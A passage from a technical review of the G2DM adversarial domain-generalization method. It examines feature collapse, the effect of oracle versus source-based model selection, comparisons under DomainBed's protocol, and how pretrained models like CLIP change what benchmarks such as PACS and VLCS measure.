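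The trees are also not the classifiers the theorem refers to, and another type of classifier might find differences they miss. The check does not use task labels, so it gives no information about label mismatch. Finally, divergence may be low because the encoder removed only the style differences between the domains, or because it removed most of the information in the images, leaving little for any classifier to find.

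### When the features collapse

The second possibility is a risk in adversarial training. The task loss stops the encoder from sending every image to the same point, but the encoder can still send every horse to one point and every dog to another. If each source had the same share of horses, no discriminator could then tell the sources apart, and the task classifier would still be perfect on the training data. An encoder might map all the horses in the sources to one point based on their manes and discard everything else about their shape. The classifier would then have no information with which to identify a sketch of a horse without a mane.

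Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect on PACS. They trained a network with ERM for 600 steps and then switched on either DANN or CDANN, a variant that takes the class into account when matching domains. They measured the similarity of each example's features to those of its nearest neighbours, the coding rate (roughly the number of bits needed to describe a batch of features to a fixed precision), and the average coding rate within each class. All three stayed stable under ERM and, they report, dropped sharply under both adversarial methods.

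The coding rates are better evidence than the first measure, whose drop is puzzling because neighbours should become more similar in a collapse. The authors normalized the features before computing the overall rate, so the drop in that rate shows that the features varied in fewer directions, not just that their values shrank. The method is meant to cause some loss of this kind, because it has to remove information about the domain, and the coding rate alone cannot distinguish this from the loss of useful information.

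The effect on accuracy is therefore more informative. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the coding rate to DANN and tested it on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals. Average accuracy on the unseen hospital rose from 65.6% to 73.8%, compared with 70.3% for ERM. The spread over ten runs was large, about seven or eight points, but a gain this large suggests that collapse was a substantial part of DANN's problem there. On PovertyMap, a dataset for predicting wealth from satellite images, the correlation for the worst group rose only from 0.45 to 0.47, well within the spread.

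Collapse may also depend on the number of domains. In *Supplementary Material for Localized Adversarial Domain Generalization*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues again found collapse on VLCS but much less on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photos with 323 domains. They suggest that a discriminator is hard to train on so many domains and therefore has little influence on the encoder. G2DM's image experiments have two or three sources, the range where collapse was severe.

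The same authors question how much the domains' features differed before matching. In their plots of PACS features from plain ERM, images already group by class across domains, and the remaining differences between domains are small local clusters. DANN left many of these clusters in place. Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive. If it holds, an adversarial method can fail to remove the remaining differences between domains while still discarding useful information.

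Zhu and colleagues list the G2DM preprint among the adversarial methods but did not run it, so it is unknown whether its features collapse. Training pushes its encoder toward collapse, as it does DANN's, and the task loss is the only term in its objective that could prevent this.

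## Accuracy in the paper's experiments and in DomainBed

Albuquerque and colleagues tested G2DM on two image benchmarks, VLCS and PACS, and on EEG recordings. For the images, they held out each domain in turn and trained on the other three. In the main comparison, they used AlexNet as the encoder and averaged results over three random seeds.

Besides ERM, the comparison included invariant risk minimization (IRM) and JiGen. IRM looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every source domain. JiGen also trains the network to put shuffled pieces of an image back in order.

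On VLCS, G2DM averaged 75.92%, IRM 75.17% and ERM 74.92%. On PACS, G2DM averaged 73.55%, JiGen 73.38% and ERM 71.61%. G2DM beat ERM by 1.0 percentage point on VLCS and 1.9 on PACS, but its 0.17-point lead over JiGen is too small to mean much with three seeds.

G2DM's lead over ERM on VLCS comes mostly from LabelMe, where it was 7.2 points more accurate. It also beat ERM by 1.5 points on SUN09, but was 2.3 points behind on VOC2007 and 2.4 behind on Caltech-101. Without LabelMe, ERM would have the higher average by about 1.1 points.

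### Test labels and tuning

All these averages depend on oracle selection, because they are the best accuracies on the unseen domain's test data. A real user has no labels from that domain, so they could not tell which model to keep.

Suppose, for example, that accuracy on the unseen domain fluctuates during training around a constant level, with a standard deviation of one point, and that 100 checkpoints vary independently. The best checkpoint will score about 2.5 points higher than a checkpoint picked at random would on average. Real checkpoints resemble their neighbours, so the gain is usually smaller. But the gain is larger when accuracy fluctuates more, and adversarial training is often less steady than ordinary training. Oracle selection may therefore help G2DM more than ERM, even when both methods use it.

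The tuning was also unequal. G2DM's settings came from a search of 200 runs, while ERM used settings from the JiGen paper and IRM used settings for Colored MNIST, a set of red and blue handwritten digits. The paper's public code, *Code to reproduce the experiments from the preprint*, has example commands in which IRM has the same learning rate and penalty weight on VLCS and PACS, while G2DM's settings differ between the two. A search of the same size might have raised the scores of ERM and IRM, and G2DM's lead over IRM on VLCS was only 0.75 points.

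Albuquerque and colleagues also measured accuracy on PACS when models were selected without test labels. They chose models by either the lowest loss or the highest accuracy on source data. The table gives G2DM's average accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Oracle selection | Source loss | Source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 73.45 | 68.82 | 65.56 |
| ResNet-18 | 83.34 | 81.16 | 81.10 |

With AlexNet, selecting models without test labels instead of with them (oracle selection) lowered G2DM's accuracy by 4.6 to 7.9 points, far more than its lead over ERM. With ResNet-18, the drop was only about 2.2 points. G2DM's 68.82% with AlexNet, obtained without test labels, can't be fairly compared with ERM's 71.61%, which depends on oracle selection. The paper gives G2DM's oracle average with AlexNet as both 73.55% and 73.45%.

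Source loss may have worked better than source accuracy with AlexNet because source accuracy can reach its ceiling early. Many checkpoints then have nearly the same accuracy but still differ in loss.

The authors deserve credit for publishing these lower figures and urging others to do the same. Many researchers at the time did not explain how they chose their hyperparameters, so they may have used test data.

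### Emotion recognition from EEG

In the EEG experiment, the task was to recognize emotions from recordings of 15 people, with each person as a domain. G2DM reached 55.77% accuracy and ERM 51.98% with source data used for validation. With oracle selection, they reached 60.26% and 56.82%.

The EEG results are better evidence for G2DM than the image results, because the paper reports both methods' scores under both selection rules and G2DM's lead hardly changes, from 3.8 points without test labels to 3.4 with them. The lead is somewhat surprising, since covariate shift is a doubtful assumption for EEG, and 15 people is a small sample. Selection mattered more than the method, as ERM selected with test labels was more accurate than G2DM selected without them.

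The paper lists these results alongside scores from domain adaptation methods. Those methods had access to unlabelled recordings from the test person, so their scores indicate what the extra data can offer and are not a direct comparison.

### DomainBed's protocol

Differences in tuning and selection were common in the field. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to remove them (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2021). They ran 14 algorithms on seven image benchmarks under the same conditions, testing each algorithm with each choice of unseen domain, and trained 58,000 models in total.

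1. Split every domain at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%). Use the large parts for training and for the final test, and the small parts for model selection.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and train a model with each.
3. Pick one of the 20 with a fixed selection rule, and measure its accuracy on the large part of the unseen domain.
4. Repeat the whole procedure three times with new splits, hyperparameters and initial weights.

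Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules. Source validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on the small parts of the source domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each source in turn, picks the hyperparameters that work best on the held-out sources, and then retrains on all the sources. Oracle selection uses the small part of the unseen domain but is limited to the last checkpoint of each run. They do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods, and they argue that an algorithm without its own selection rule is incomplete.

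The three rules make different assumptions. Source validation measures only the risk on the sources, so it suits cases where the unseen domain resembles the sources. A method that matches features may slightly increase the source risk while reducing the distance to new domains, and source validation cannot detect that benefit. Leave-one-domain-out validation can, but each of its trial models is trained on one fewer source.

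### G2DM beside DomainBed's ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared G2DM's published VLCS average of 75.9%, the best earlier result, with 77.5% for their own ERM with source validation. They did not run G2DM themselves. The table also includes their ERM result with oracle selection.

| VLCS accuracy (%) | Caltech-101 | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2DM, as published | 95.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 71.1 | 75.9 |
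| DomainBed's ERM, source validation | 97.7 | 64.3 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 77.5 |
| DomainBed's ERM, oracle selection | 97.6 | 67.9 | 70.9 | 74.0 | 77.6 |

The comparison is uneven, with advantages on both sides. DomainBed's ERM used ResNet-50, a much stronger network than AlexNet, and more data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images). G2DM used oracle selection. It still led by 3.3 points on LabelMe, but that lead disappears when ERM also uses oracle selection.

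ERM's advantage probably comes mostly from its network. With ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-50, DomainBed's ERM scored 75.8% on VLCS, about the same as G2DM with AlexNet. Augmentation does not seem to have helped on VLCS, since ERM with ResNet-50 scored 78.6% without it.

One of DomainBed's main claims also depends on this comparison between a ResNet-50 and G2DM's AlexNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that ERM outperforms the best published methods over four benchmarks, with an average accuracy of 81.9% against 81.6%. Without VLCS, the published methods lead by 83.5% to 83.3%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that their larger network is one reason for ERM's strength.

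PACS allows a somewhat fairer comparison. DomainBed's ERM with ResNet-18 scored between 79.1% and 79.6% with source validation, and G2DM with the same network scored 1.5 to 2 points higher, at 81.1%, when the model was selected by source accuracy. But the two results come from different code, data splits and tuning budgets, and if test labels were used earlier to choose the hyperparameters, selecting a checkpoint with source data does not correct for that.

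DomainBed also provides some evidence on the effect of a larger search. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised the number of trials for ERM on PACS from 20 to 100, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.0% with oracle selection, fell from 85.5% to 85.2% with source validation, and rose from 83.0% to 84.4% with leave-one-domain-out validation. The oracle gain of 1.3 points is of the same order as G2DM's lead over ERM in the original experiments, where only G2DM had a 200-run search.

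### The related methods that DomainBed ran

DomainBed included four methods that match distributions. DANN and its class-conditional variant C-DANN use discriminators, as G2DM does. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across sources, and MMD reduces a kernel-based distance between their distributions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over all seven benchmarks, from the 2021 version of the paper. The July 2020 version covered only nine methods and has slightly different figures.

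| Method | Source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| C-DANN | 65.6 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, but in their table CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation. Most of that lead comes from Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photos, and Colored MNIST, where results varied a lot between repetitions. The claim holds for the other two selection rules. They also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant.

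MMD's low average is partly due to DomainNet, a benchmark with 345 classes. MMD scored 23.4% there with a standard error of 9.5 points, so some runs probably failed. Over the other six benchmarks, with source validation, MMD is less than one point behind ERM.

DANN is the closest of these methods to G2DM, and its results were mixed. With source validation, it beat ERM by 1.1 points on VLCS but trailed it by 1.9 on PACS. With oracle selection, its lead on VLCS grew to 2.1 points, but it was one point behind ERM over all seven benchmarks. The selection rule therefore does not explain why DANN failed to beat ERM overall.

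Small differences from ERM are partly expected, because many of the methods have a coefficient that controls how strongly they differ from ERM, and a hyperparameter search can set it close to zero. If matching helps, it should produce a clear gain on at least one dataset. The best candidate is CORAL's 2.2-point gain on OfficeHome, a benchmark of everyday objects.

These results are only indirect evidence about G2DM, because none of the four methods used its one-versus-all discriminators. Sicilia and colleagues mention such discriminators as an option but used a single multiclass discriminator in their own experiments. An October 2024 copy of the project page for Facebook Research's *DomainBed* (2020) lists 32 entries under available algorithms, many contributed by outside researchers, and G2DM is not among them. There seems to be no published independent rerun of G2DM, although its code is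 public.

### Newer baselines and pretrained models

CORAL's lead over ERM in DomainBed shrank or reversed in later runs. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) includes new runs of both methods with ResNet-50. On OfficeHome, CORAL scored 67.3% and ERM 67.1%, a lead of 0.2 points compared with 2.2 in DomainBed. On Terra Incognita, CORAL scored 41.6% and ERM 49.0%, whereas CORAL had led by 1.5 points in DomainBed. Researchers may not very carefully tune a baseline they rerun for comparison with their own method, but the change is large enough to make CORAL's original advantage doubtful.

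Teterwak and colleagues (2025) report in *ERM++* that an improved version of ERM (ordinary training) raised accuracy over earlier ERM baselines on five data sets, by over 5% with ResNet-50 and over 15% with ViT-B/16, a more recent type of image network. ERM++ also beat all the published methods they considered on DomainBed's data sets. Other papers still compare against the old runs. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for example, reprints DomainBed's figures for ERM, DANN, MMD and CORAL.

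The choice of pretrained model now matters far more than the choice between these methods. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained with ERM on features from DINOv2, which is trained on images alone, averaged 87.6% on PACS with the smallest model and 96.1% with the largest. With features from the largest CLIP model tested, which is trained on images and their captions, the average was 98.6%, so a matching method could add at most 1.4 percentage points.

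The same paper also tested the opposite of G2DM's approach by giving the classifier short descriptions of the domain, such as "a photo". This usually beat pooled ERM, most clearly with mid-sized models and only marginally with the largest.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also tested adversarial matching directly on CLIP, and DANN did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's own method did better than ordinary fine-tuning by keeping domain information in the encoder and making only the final decision independent of it. One plausible explanation is that CLIP's features already separate style from content fairly well, so forcing the encoder to remove style mostly damages them. This is evidence against applying DANN to such models, though G2DM's discriminators might behave differently.

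### What the benchmarks measure

CLIP's high scores do not necessarily mean that it generalizes to new domains. Its web training data probably included many sketches, cartoons and paintings, so the "unseen" domain in PACS is not really unseen. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* cites a 2024 experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who retrained CLIP on natural images only. Its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet, a standard photo collection. A weaker version of the problem affects the original G2DM experiments, because AlexNet and ResNet-18 started from pretrained weights. When Photo was the unseen domain, the encoder had probably already been trained on many photographs.

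LabelMe has a different problem. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) tests a method that adapts CLIP to unlabelled test images as they arrive, which is an easier setting than domain generalization. The method reached 89.2% on the sketches in PACS, where G2DM with AlexNet had 66.2%, but only 68.6% on LabelMe, one point more than G2DM. Since such different models all stop just below 70%, the labels are a likely cause. For instance, a street scene may contain both a car and a person, and it may be labelled "car" in one collection and "person" in another. Matching features would not fix such a difference in labelling rules. G2DM's lead on VLCS came mainly from LabelMe, which would then be a poor test of whether matching works.

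Another limitation is that existing benchmarks such as VLCS and PACS have too few classes and images to evaluate models like CLIP properly, according to *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025). *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) still uses both, along with four other data sets, and follows DomainBed's protocol, but none of its key baselines is an adversarial matching method like DANN or G2DM.

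Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already questioned whether these were the right data sets. They point out that someone who needs to classify cartoons can label a few, and they suggest medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities as more realistic tests. DomainBed has since added Camelyon17, the hospital tissue images that Zhu and colleagues used.
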